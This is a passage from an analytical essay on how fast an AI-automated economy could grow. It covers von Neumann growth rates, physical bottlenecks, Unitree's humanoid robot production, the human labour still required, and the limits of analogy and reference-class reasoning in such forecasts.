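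With a two-year lag, g falls to 0.38 and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. More productive equipment also helps less, since doubling a to 1.6 raises g only to 0.54 when most of the time is spent waiting for construction. The very short doubling times from re-optimised methods therefore depend on fast construction.

(The fourth row of the table also shows 0.59, but this is partly a coincidence. The full model has a one-month lag for equipment, a six-month lag for buildings, and mines that need twice as much capital as today's.)

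The average lag is shorter than the construction time because builders don't commit all the equipment and materials on the first day. If a factory takes six months to build and spending is spread evenly, the average piece of equipment or material sits idle for about three months. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months, giving an average lag of two or three months.

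This may be the most optimistic part of the calculation. The shorter lags in the series exclude all time spent on permits and on waiting for items such as power transformers. A transformer takes only about three months to make, but buyers can now wait years for one. Ignoring the queue makes sense once the factories that make transformers have multiplied along with everything else, but early in a boom the queue could easily get longer.

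### Getting there from today's economy

All these rates apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but not nearly enough machinery and metal. In the two-industry example, if $70 of the $100 of machinery were in materials plants, the other $30 could make only $50 of machines a year. After $10 of replacements, $40 would be left for growth, so the economy would start at half its maximum rate, with many of its materials plants idle.

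A simple formula gives the rough length of the transition. Suppose investors put a share s of today's output Y into a new automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at the von Neumann rate g. Its stock of equipment K then follows

dK/dt = gK + sY.

If it starts from nothing and the rest of the economy stays the same size, K(t) = (sY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Let κ be the capital-output ratio, the value of equipment and buildings needed for each dollar of yearly output. Total output has doubled when the new sector produces as much as the old economy, which happens when K = κY. Setting the two expressions equal gives e^(gt) = 1 + gκ/s, and so

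t = (1/g)·ln(1 + g·κ/s).

Suppose g = 0.6 and κ = 3. American business invests about 13% of national output in buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the new sector, output would double in 4.5 years. If investors put in only 0.1% of national output, it would take 12.5 years. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 less than triples the time, because the sector soon grows mostly by reinvesting its own output. The growth rate matters much more. Halving g to 0.3, with investment still at 13%, lengthens the doubling time from 4.5 years to 6.9.

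Binder then models the transition with 71 industries. A planner decides how much each industry should produce and how much new capacity to build, but can't use more capacity than exists or let consumption fall below today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, because the economy makes so little of them now. Electricity and other utilities grow the slowest of the essential industries, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. He therefore treats energy output as the best single measure of the economy's size. The table gives the years until energy output doubles and quadruples, with plant running round the clock.

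| Share of output invested | No lag | Half-year lag | One-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6, then 4.5 | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.8, then 8.4 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 | 6.7, then over 10 |

With the lags and savings he considers most plausible, energy output first doubles in roughly four to five years. The second doubling takes about half as long because the economy is by then making a much better mix of goods. Investing more than about 70% of output makes almost no difference, since machinery makers can't expand any faster. Scrapping existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, because most of them are in use and houses contain little that is useful for making turbines.

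Robots are not the main constraint in this model. Their number reaches tens of millions within a few years, though the model doesn't show whether suppliers could make the parts that quickly. Binder expects physical goods to become more expensive at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, and more people might even work in factories during the boom.

Unlike real investors, the planner knows from the first day that full automation has arrived and never builds the wrong plant. Real firms would need time to believe in the opportunity, and their first automated construction projects would probably go slowly. On the other hand, many of the necessary factories may already exist by the time robots can do everything, and better technology could speed up the later doublings. Binder leaves out these effects because he thinks they are at least as hard to estimate as the lags.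 Four to five years is therefore a reasonable guess for the first doubling if investment went well, but it could easily take longer.

### Chips, mines and fuels

Some readers of the series expected chip-making to limit growth because it is very complex, its plants take a long time to build, and the machines that print the most advanced chips are particularly hard to make in larger numbers. Binder replies that robots and chips are such a small part of the automated economy that even a tenfold rise in their cost wouldn't slow growth significantly. But in his own series, the doubling time at today's plant use rises from 15 months to just over two years if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing.

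An industry can account for a tiny share of total cost and still hold up the whole economy if nothing else can do its job. *The AI Industrial Explosion* later uses this principle to set an upper limit on growth. Each industry has a payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself and all the inputs that went into it. The economy can't grow faster than the essential industry with the longest payback time allows. Binder concedes that he hasn't studied chip-making in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in the tables. Society could get by with older types of chip, which are easier to make, but each AI worker would then need more energy and equipment. I think chips are the least settled of the physical objections.

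Mining is less of a concern. Faster growth means mining poorer ore, especially for copper, the metal that matters most. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Halving the grade doubles the rock that must be processed, and so roughly doubles the equipment needed per tonne of copper. Binder estimates that an economy five times today's size would mine ore at about 0.25%, and one ten times the size would mine ore at about 0.15%, using 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne as today. Below about 0.1%, the copper is dispersed in ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring well before grades fall that far. Since mining is only about 1% of output, Binder finds that poorer ores lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

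Oil would run short much sooner. The world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and has about 1,500 billion left to recover. By the series' estimates, doubling the economy's stock of equipment and buildings would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and reaching five times today's stock would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. An economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power could keep growing, but Binder estimates that its doubling time would be closer to two years than one at today's costs. That is probably a better starting figure than the headline one for anyone who expects governments to care about the climate.

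### Consumption and regulation

People would want to consume some of the output. If an economy reinvests only half of what it could, its growth rate halves, and a doubling time of 10 months becomes 20. Binder points out that consumption would then also double every 20 months, so people could become rich quickly without stopping growth. We now consume about four-fifths of what we produce, but he argues that this is partly because extra factories are useless without extra workers to staff them.

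A related objection is that there wouldn't be enough demand for so much output. Factories depend on somebody eventually buying what they make, and a household can use only so many cars. Demand could still come from governments in an arms race, or from owners who want more factories for their own sake. Binder expects competition to push countries and companies to reinvest most of their output. That is plausible for rivals who fear each other, but it is a claim about politics, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it.

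Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that it could stop it, because a country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than one that didn't, and "someone would say yes". Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a July 2026 interview with him, presents annual doubling as possible even under heavy regulation, perhaps because the 2017 data already come from a regulated economy. His faster rates, though, use construction times that exclude permitting.

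The argument that some country would say yes also depends on which country it is. A small permissive country would need chips, turbines and machine tools from countries that might have refused. If only a few countries have a nearly complete industrial base, their governments could delay the process for years, even if they couldn't prevent it forever. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, but a few years could double the interval between capable robots and self-sustaining production.

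He also thinks that a few tasks machines can't do would matter little at first, because people freed from other work could do them. How well this argument holds depends on the tasks.

### Possible or likely

Someone who reposted the same interview, Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals "very little about its likelihood". This seems right, because the von Neumann rate is a maximum and the transition model finds the best path a planner could take. Neither includes a probability that robots will be able to do all the necessary work, that investors will pay for them, or that governments will allow it.

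*The Limits to Explosive Growth*, an essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation, criticises earlier forecasts for relying on an AK model, in which output rises in proportion to capital, without diminishing returns. Its author expects AI to accelerate growth greatly, but by orders of magnitude less than those forecasts predict. Binder's method improves considerably on the AK model by replacing the single quantity of capital with hundreds of real industries. It still behaves like an AK model once the economy has settled into the right mix, because it assumes the economy can make more of every input. If the economy can't make more of an essential input, such as suitable sites, permits or a human skill, growth will eventually slow to the rate at which that input grows.

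*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) also reaches a mixed conclusion after reviewing nine arguments against explosive growth. It concludes that most of them are unlikely to be decisive and that explosive growth is plausible, but that high confidence is unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production.

According to the calculations, today's equipment could reproduce itself in a year or two if machines could do all the work. A forecaster who expects growth of a few per cent a year must therefore think that automation will stay incomplete or that people will limit its use. Binder makes much the same point about economists' forecasts. He also says that current AI systems are not close to AGI and that his own attempts to automate his job have failed.

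## Which tasks still need people, and how much does the remainder matter?

Binder and Forethought both measure time from the point when machines can do all the work. In late 2026 machines are far from that point. Humanoid robots mostly go to laboratories, classrooms and stage shows, and people still assemble them. But output could grow a great deal while people did the last few per cent of the work, so the size of that remainder matters less for growth than for whether production could continue without people.

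### What general-purpose robots do now

Unitree's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), the Chinese robot maker's prospectus for a Shanghai listing, is the most detailed public record of how one company makes humanoids. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, which it says is more than any other company, at an average price of about $25,000.

Few of them went to work in factories. Research and education brought in 73.6% of the company's humanoid revenue and industrial uses only about 9%, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, which cites the filing. Even the 9% was mostly for robots that greeted visitors and gave tours. That detail comes from Robohorizon's *The Robotics Bubble Isn't Demos, It's the Deployment Nightmare*, a summary of an essay by Yang York, co-founder of the robotics company Dyna. York puts Unitree's revenue from real manufacturing tasks at about $2 million,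 which would buy some 80 robots at the average price. (Robohorizon applies the 73.6% to all of Unitree's revenue. eWeek's narrower reading is more plausible, because over 40% of the revenue came from four-legged robots, which have many industrial and household buyers.)

Other makers don't seem to be much further along. According to Robohorizon, Elon Musk said on an earnings call in January 2026 that effectively no Optimus robots were doing useful work in Tesla's factories. In May, Unitree still described Optimus as a machine for internal development and testing. Figure, an American company, began trials in a car plant in 2024, and several Chinese firms concentrate on industrial customers. But Unitree considers the whole industrial market to be at the validation stage. Unitree has some reason to play down a market in which its rivals specialise, but The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, also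 reports that demand comes mostly from universities and government-backed projects.

Four-legged robots are used more widely in industry. Chinese power, oil and steel companies use them to inspect substations, chemical parks and underground coal mines in place of people, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*. The robots carry cameras, laser scanners and gas sensors. This automates dangerous work, but inspection is only the first part of maintenance, and people are still needed to repair the faults the robots find, such as an overheating transformer.

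The most automated factories rely on fixed machines. Some, called "lights-out" factories, can run for a while with nobody on the floor. But Cotra points out that even in almost fully automated factories, someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee thinks this arrangement will last because a robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task more cheaply and reliably than a humanoid, as long as a person sets a box of parts next to it. He guesses that chip plants have already automated most of their routine tasks and keep people mainly to fix the machines. Neither Cotra nor Lee has figures to support these claims.

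### Do robots build robots?

Unitree has tested its AI control model in its own factory, which may be the closest its humanoids have come to building other humanoids. Unitree describes this as research and trial deployment, and it had not put the model into its products at scale by the end of 2025.

People do the assembly at Unitree, and most of them are hired through labour contractors. The company's spending on contract labour rose from 12 million yuan in 2023 to 68 million (about $10 million) in 2025. That is about five times the 13 million yuan it had paid for all the production machinery it owned at the end of 2025. Unitree gives no fixed capacity figure because it can move workers between lines as orders change.

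Outside firms make most of what goes into a Unitree robot. Unitree designs its own motors, gearboxes and joints, but it bought 794 million yuan of materials in 2025. About half of this was mechanical parts, such as castings and machined pieces, and most of the rest was electronics, batteries and wiring. About a fifth of the materials were imported. Outside firms also mount its circuit boards, wind its motor coils and mould its plastic. Even if humanoids took over every job in Unitree's assembly halls, they would still be a long way from copying themselves, because they would also have to take over the jobs at its suppliers and its suppliers' suppliers.

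The company also has little financial reason to hurry. Contract labour is about a tenth of its production costs, or roughly $300 for each of the nearly 32,000 robots (including four-legged ones) it made in 2025. Free robot labour in final assembly would hardly change a robot's price. RepRap's owners kept buying motors for much the same reason. The savings would be larger if the suppliers automated too, since the price of every part includes wages.

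### Hands, touch and repair

One of Unitree's humanoids can run at 10 metres a second, and another has done a sideways somersault from a standing start. Lee warns against reading much into this. Dancing is hard for people but fairly easy for robots, because it is mostly physics. Picking something up without crushing it is much harder for robots, because they have to apply exactly the right force.

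The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that robot hands are far from ready. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's discussion, summarises his case. Human dexterity depends on an extremely rich sense of touch, and we don't yet have sensors that could record the signals a hand uses, so developers can't collect the data to train robots on them. Video of people at work is a poor substitute because a camera doesn't measure how hard a finger is pressing. Brooks also warns that walking robots can fall and hurt people.

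Collier gives the common reply that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar and radar. A fingertip might combine pressure and infrared sensors, for example. Binder replies that most work doesn't need a human hand. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch, and he thinks robot hands are already better than that. He also expects factories to change to suit the robots. They could mount a tool directly on a robotic arm instead of having a person grip and trigger it.

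The split hook shows how far a crude gripper can go, but its user has a human brain and often a healthy second hand. Redesigning the work is a stronger reply, and even Lee accepts part of it. He thinks cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks if we gave the world's machines bigger knobs. Such redesign would be easy in new factories and much harder in old mines, crawl spaces and substations. The old equipment would matter a lot during the first doubling of industry, when robots would still depend on it. It would matter less as industry grew, because after four doublings at least fifteen-sixteenths of all equipment would be new.

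Lee worries at least as much about durability. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, or 1,000 hours of work. A robot whose elbow motor wore out every week would have gone back to the factory about five times by then.

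Frequent breakdowns are less of a problem if robots can do the repairs. Suppose a robot fails after every F hours of work and takes R hours of labour to fix. Each hour of work creates R/F hours of repair. If the robot fails weekly (F = 168) and takes eight hours to fix, the ratio is about 5%, which a robot workforce could easily spare. But if people have to do the repairs, a million such robots need 8 million hours of human labour a week, or 200,000 full-time technicians. If the robots fail once a year instead, about 3,800 technicians are enough.

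### Is software or hardware the tighter limit?

Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than hardware does. Binder agrees and cites remote control as evidence. Operators have handled radioactive material through mechanical arms since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery with remote-controlled machines. If a machine can do a job under a person's control but not on its own, the software must be what is missing.

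This shows that the hardware can do some skilled work, but not that it can do so cheaply or for long. Binder himself says remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. A better test would be whether an operator could do an ordinary factory job through a humanoid at a worker's pace, for months, without constant repairs. If so, Cotra and Binder would be right that the bodies are good enough.

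Unitree also plans to spend most heavily on software, with 48% of the 4.2 billion yuan budgeted for its listing projects going to AI models, 26% to robot bodies and 15% to a new factory. This may be partly because it is behind on software, having spent its research money mainly on bodies and movement control until 2024. Unitree says the obstacles to large-scale use include the models' inability to cope with unfamiliar situations and the limited precision and durability of robot hands. It also concedes that people and conventional robots are still better value in many industrial settings.

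Software problems may also take a long time to solve. York argues that models need feedback from robots failing in real workplaces, and that the industry has hardly begun to collect it. Factories don't use robots that aren't good enough, so those robots don't produce the data that would improve them. York has a commercial interest in this argument because his company uses it to sell robots, but Unitree also says that it had not yet collected real-world data on a large scale.

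Software probably limits what robots can do today more than hardware does. Robot bodies already sell for the price of a car, and many buyers are researchers still working out how to control them. Hardware may matter more later, when the question is how many people are still needed to keep the robots running.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that workers have but that isn't written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this may not be in any manual.

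The attempt to move chip-making to the United States raises a milder version of the same problem. Collier notes that people discussing the move keep bringing up a shortage of workers with the right training. Lee suspects that the main difficulty may be passing the Taiwanese experts' knowledge on to American workers, though he says he doesn't know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. If he is right, robots that only took over routine tasks would do little to help.

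Cotra has two replies. First, companies will train AI on this work through reinforcement learning (rewarding a system for good results) because it will be profitable. She expects that within a year or two, demand for AI chips will exceed what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, can supply. That would give everyone involved a strong reason to automate whatever limits production. Second, AI may become good enough at learning that it can do without the experts. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

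The first reply is persuasive for chip plants, but it requires the experts to cooperate while they are still around. Collier points out that it is also weaker for the thousands of dull products that chip plants depend on, because nobody stands to make a fortune by automating any one of them. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these, just as language models learned essay-writing, coding and history together from very broad training.

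The second reply depends on how long the trial and error takes. Experiments in a chip plant use up wafers and machine time, so a clever AI can't run them as fast as it can think. The delay may be tolerable if people are still around and older plants are still producing. If the people are gone, the AI has to relearn chipmaking before its existing chips wear out, and Lee's timescale of decades would be far too long.

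### How far output can grow with some human work

Suppose that each unit of output takes h hours of work, that people can supply N hours in total, and that they must do a share r of the work themselves. Output Y then can't exceed

Y = N / (r·h).

When people do everything, r is 1 and the limit is N/h. Cutting their share to r raises the limit by a factor of 1/r. In Binder's example, people must do 5% of the work, so output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. If they must do only 1%, it can grow 100-fold.

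The table shows how many doublings this allows. It also shows how many people would be needed to keep output at today's level, assuming a world workforce of roughly 3.6 billion and the same share in every industry.

| Share of work left to people | Growth before labour runs short | Doublings | Workers needed at today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20-fold | 4.3 | 180 million |
| 1% | 100-fold | 6.6 | 36 million |
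| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 10 | 3.6 million |
| 1 part in 3.6 million | 3.6 million-fold | 21.8 | 1,000 |

Lee's guess that an AI-run society would need tens of millions of people is therefore about what we would expect if machines did 99% of today's work. Cotra's figure of a thousand people would require almost perfect automation, or an industry far smaller than today's.

An economy that doubled every year would reach a 20-fold limit in a little over four years. Binder expects engineers to have automated the remaining tasks by then. If they haven't, output can keep growing, but no faster than people's share of the work shrinks, apart from any growth in the workforce. For output to keep doubling every year, that share would have to halve every year, from 5% to 2.5%, then to 1.25%, and so on, even though the last tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

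The formula, like Binder's argument about freed workers, assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. That is reasonable if the work is carrying boxes. But if only today's specialists can do the last 5%, and they are already fully employed, output can't grow until somebody trains more of them. If retraining could double their number, output could double. AI that gave instructions through an earpiece would help, because it could let anyone physically able do an expert's job.

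Instructions don't help with distance, though. At a mine that runs day and night, 1% of the time is about 14 minutes a day. If the need can arise at any moment and the nearest town is hours away, the mine may have to keep someone on site around the clock. That is 24 hours of human time for 14 minutes of work, so the mine can't get near the 100-fold limit. Lee's example of the mine in Chile illustrates this problem. Sites that could save up their small jobs for a weekly visit would need far fewer people.

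### Why the last 1% defeats self-sufficiency

Under Cotra's definition, no humans are left, so N in the formula is zero. If r is above zero, the output limit is also zero, whether people were doing 5% of the work or 0.001%. An economy could therefore grow 100-fold with people doing 1% of the work and still be unable to produce anything without them.

Production wouldn't stop at once. Suppose robots can do every job except rebuild a type of pump that every power station needs, and that these pumps fail at random after ten years on average. The fraction still working after t years is e^(−t/10), so half have failed after about seven years and nearly two-thirds after ten.

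The result depends on the missing job being essential. The AIs can do without the last 1% of tasks if it consists of hairdressing and live music, but not if it includes replacing a seal in a chip-making machine, even if that takes only a few hundred people worldwide. The percentage of tasks automated is therefore as poor a guide to self-sufficiency as a percentage of mass.

The milestones could also arrive in the opposite order. A small industry might run without people by using old-fashioned chips, clumsy robots and simple machines designed for easy repair, even if it took many years to double. But companies have little reason to build one, because as long as people are available, it is cheaper to hire someone for the last 1% of the work.

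## When does an analogy support a forecast?

Nobody has timed how long a fully automated economy takes to arise, so most forecasts rely partly on analogy. An analogical argument uses the known similarities between a source and a target to conclude that they share some further feature. Such arguments range from nearly as good as measurement to barely better than guesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), engineers can predict stresses in a planned structure from the flow of water through pipes, because similar equations govern both. Thomas Reid made a much weaker argument in 1785, when he suggested that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis.

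### Which similarities count

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables, with one column for the source (the known case) and one for the target (the case being forecast). Rows that match are the positive analogy and rows that differ are the negative analogy, terms that come from John Maynard Keynes. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source that may or may not hold for the target, including the one being forecast. The table below puts Lee's comparison of humanoids with sidewalk delivery robots in this form.

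| | Delivery robots (source) | Humanoid robots (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Looked promising early; must cope with places built for people | The same |
| Negative analogy | One simple job, no hands | Many jobs, most of them needing hands |
| Neutral analogy | Still not everywhere six years later | Unknown |

Counting the matching rows in such a table can mislead, because irrelevant similarities are easy to find. John Stuart Mill gave some support to counting, since he thought that every similarity not known to be irrelevant made the conclusion a little more probable. But consider "the same colour as" for swans and "the same length as" for lines. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this similarity gives us no reason to think that lines of the same length do.

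Hesse required a causal connection between the properties two cases share and the property being inferred. This is slightly too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too, without knowing of any cause that connected the properties. He then called for an experiment, which forecasters of an automated economy can't run.

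The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that people drawing an analogy carry over the relations between things and discard the features of the things themselves. A battery is like a reservoir because both store and release energy, whether or not both are cylindrical. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planets, which helps explain why the planets orbit it, and ignore the fact that the sun is hotter.

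Surface resemblance strongly influences which cases come to mind. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to argue persuasively about a situation that paralleled the plot of a film they had seen. When the surface details also matched, 70% used the film, compared with 30% when they didn't. Someone forecasting the spread of humanoids will probably think of other robots before contract labour, whichever is the better guide.

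Matching relations can mislead too. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Because cold makes life harder, this argument is stronger for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though Mars today is frozen and so resembles Antarctica more closely.

The philosopher Paul Bartha sets two conditions for an analogy to support an inference. In the source, the known similarities must have a clear causal, statistical or mathematical link to the feature we want to infer. The target must also have no critical difference that would break that link. Binder compares humanoids to cars, which use similar motors, batteries, electronics and sensors, and infers that a humanoid made in car-like numbers should cost tens of thousands of dollars. This meets the first condition, because parts and production volume largely determine what a car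 costs. It probably meets the second, unless hands turn out to need much more expensive parts. The comparison doesn't help predict how long a robot's fingers will last or how soon a factory could find work for the robot.

### Possibility, speed and obstacles

Forecasters use analogies to argue that a development is possible, that it will happen at a certain speed, or that some obstacle will hold it back. A single case can be enough to show that something is possible, but it usually reveals little about how fast it will happen.

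Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that industry will never copy itself without people, 40% that it will do so with a doubling time of one year, and 40% that the doubling time will be ten years. A convincing proof of possibility rules out "never" and leaves the other two at 50% each. The one-year forecast has gained ten points, but so has its rival. In general,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if one year) / P(evidence if ten years).

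To be evidence about speed, the proof would have to be more likely under one forecast than the other. Both forecasts assume that copying is possible, so the proof is equally likely under either, and the likelihood ratio is 1.

A fast source case is better evidence, but it may show only that a speed is achievable. Tesla's Shanghai factory shows that a company can build a car plant in under six months, but most factories take much longer. To use an analogy to forecast a typical speed, a forecaster has to show that the slowest step is the same in both cases.

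An obstacle in the source case also carries over to the target only if its cause is present there. RepRap's owners had little reason to print their own motors because they could buy them cheaply, but a factory on the Moon couldn't, so it wouldn't face this obstacle. The target may also have obstacles of its own that studying the source wouldn't reveal, so a source case without serious obstacles is only mildly reassuring.

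### Reference class tennis

A forecast based on many past cases still depends on which cases we count as similar, because any event belongs to many classes and its probability can change with the class we choose. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) describes statistical tools that can reduce the problem across many predictions made at once, such as an insurer's. Those tools can't solve it for an individual case like the first automated economy.

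On the forum Less Wrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the name "reference class tennis" for arguments over which class of past events to compare a new one with. His *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) discusses the arrival of AI that improves itself. One forum member classed it with beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which began a faster kind of growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude only that cautious forecasts would look foolish. Whatever happened, someone could claim afterwards to have chosen the right class.

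Even within a single class, the forecast depends on the method. According to figures Yudkowsky quotes, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers doubled every 860 years. The industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a doubling time of one to two weeks. But the three earlier transitions shortened the doubling time by factors of about 150, 270 and 60, and applying those factors to 15 years gives a doubling time between three weeks and three months. Calculations from industrial accounts give about a year.

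Base rates work well in some cases, particularly for correcting optimism. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier essays. They would have predicted more accurately by relying on when they finished those essays instead of on their plans.

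Yudkowsky accepts these results, but he would rely on a base rate only when the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Hanson (2005) had rejected a similar restriction five years earlier in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange. He proposed collecting predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before, then counting how many came true and how long they took. The reply in the thread was that nobody can simply make up a reference class when the right one isn't obvious.

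Hanson's collection would be a useful check on overconfidence, but it would reveal little about how fast factories can multiply. Yudkowsky would instead reason from causes and accept "weak, vague" predictions, which are no use for choosing between two years and twenty. A better approach is to break the interval into parts and use base rates where there are plenty of close precedents. For example, we can compare planned and actual construction times for hundreds of factories, even though nobody can look up how long an automated economy takes to double. That comparison would fairly test Binder's hope that robot crews could build a factory in three to six months, as long as we allowed for the difference between robots and human builders.

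Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complains that people now use "outside view" for much more than reference classes. They also apply it to extrapolated trends, deference to experts, and the feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. These other methods then gain credibility from experiments on base rates, which didn't test them. He doesn't object to reference classes, but wants people to say which method they are using. This seems right, because an "outside view" forecast of twenty years could be based on a hundred measured cases or on a hunch.

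### How the choice of cases misleads

A set of cases can look impressive because it leaves out the failures. Suppose ten machines all worked in early demonstrations. Five came into wide use after 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20 years, and the other five never did. The successful machines took 15 years on average, and three of the five were in wide use within that time. But a newly demonstrated machine could belong to either group, so a forecaster should put its chance of wide use within 15 years at three in ten.

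Stories about mistaken sceptics have the same flaw. Binder recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, speaking "as an expert in explosives". Binder uses the story to argue that experts can reject a surprising conclusion and be wrong. One example is enough to show this, but not how often sceptics are wrong, because people seldom retell the stories in which the sceptic was right.

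Counting related cases as independent also exaggerates the evidence. American output of aircraft, ships and tanks all rose in the Second World War, but one government was paying for all of them in the same emergency. If every pair of cases has a correlation of ρ, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating an average. With a correlation of 0.8, ten cases are worth only 1.2.

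The choice of start date can also change the result. Hanson gives two start dates for farming, about 10,000 years ago and 4700 BC. At one doubling every 860 years, the farming economy doubled about eleven times before industry if we use the first date, and seven and a half times if we use the second. If we expected the industrial economy to last for as many doublings as farming did, the choice of date would move the forecast for the next transition by almost 60 years. The same problem arises with robots, because industrial arms have been more precise than human arms for over half a century. If we count from the introduction of those arms, we will conclude that robots spread very slowly, but we have no data yet if we count from the first robot that can do a person's job.

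### Does AI spread like a machine or like a worker?

Binder expects the spread of AI workers to look "more like the arrival of skilled laborers" than the spread of cars or trains. If he is right, the long delays that followed earlier inventions are a poor guide to how quickly AI workers will spread.

Skilled workers can start quickly because employers already have jobs, tools and managers for them. A welder who moves to a new city may be useful within days. Cars, by contrast, needed roads, fuel stations and garages, and railways needed track. Speed therefore depends on how much else has to change before a new worker or technology is useful, and on how quickly more of them can be supplied.

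| Feature of AI labour | Resembles | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a task in ordinary language | A worker | Faster, because nobody has to program each job |
| Uses the tools and software already in place | A worker, if it really can | Faster, because the workplace can stay as it is |
| Needs a manufactured body for physical work | A machine | Slower, because factories must build the bodies first |
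| Needs spare parts and repairs | A machine | Slower until there are enough repairers |
| Can copy one system's skills to all the others | Software | Faster than training people one at a time |
| Has a human shape or voice | A worker | None, unless the shape lets it use existing tools |
| Is made of metal and runs on electricity | A machine | None in itself |

AGI resembles workers partly because Binder defines it that way. He describes it as something you could hand a task to, as you would to a skilled employee, so the first row is true by assumption. His evidence is that people adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet, but most of them already had a computer or phone to use it on. That evidence supports the comparison for office work, where Binder thinks it fits best. It doesn't show that robots will spread as quickly, because nowhere near enough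 robots exist yet.

The comparison also becomes weaker at larger scales. A city can absorb a thousand extra welders in a few months, but if a hundred million arrived, most would have no equipment and nothing to weld. Machinery is also scarce in the early years of Binder's own model. Even if each robot fitted in as easily as a new colleague, industry as a whole could still take years to expand.

Tracking capable robots after they leave the factory would show which of the two comparisons fits better. The number at work is limited by both the number built and the number of workplaces ready for them. If nearly every new robot is doing useful work within weeks, at sites that have changed little, robots are spreading like workers, and manufacturing limits how fast they spread. If robots sit in warehouses while engineers spend months adapting each site, they are spreading like machines. The best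 figure to collect would be the time from delivery to unsupervised work at a customer's tenth or hundredth site, since the first site is always slow. Today's humanoid sales can't provide this figure because most buyers are laboratories and schools.

### Tests for an analogy

The usual textbook advice is to look for many similarities and few differences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds such rules too vague to settle much. For forecasts of automated production, these questions are more useful:

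1. Does the source show that something is possible, how fast it goes, or what holds it back, and does the forecast claim more than that?
2. What set the pace in the source, and would the same thing set the pace in the target?
3. Which known difference is most likely to break that link?
4. Do the cases include projects that failed or stalled?
5. How many separate events do the cases come from?
6. Do the clocks start and stop at equivalent points?
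7. How much would the forecast change with another reasonable set of cases?
8. What could we observe that would show the analogy to be wrong?

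## How fast has production grown when demand suddenly jumped?

A robot that could do most manual work would attract far more orders than today's robot makers could fill. Manufacturers have faced sudden jumps in demand before, mostly in wartime, and how quickly they increased output is one of the better guides to how fast robot production could grow. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, April 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, uses six such cases to estimate that humanoid robot production could reach 10 to 30 million a year within three years of a jump in demand. Its estimate is lower when based on how long factories take to build and how many parts suppliers can make.

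### Robot production in 2025

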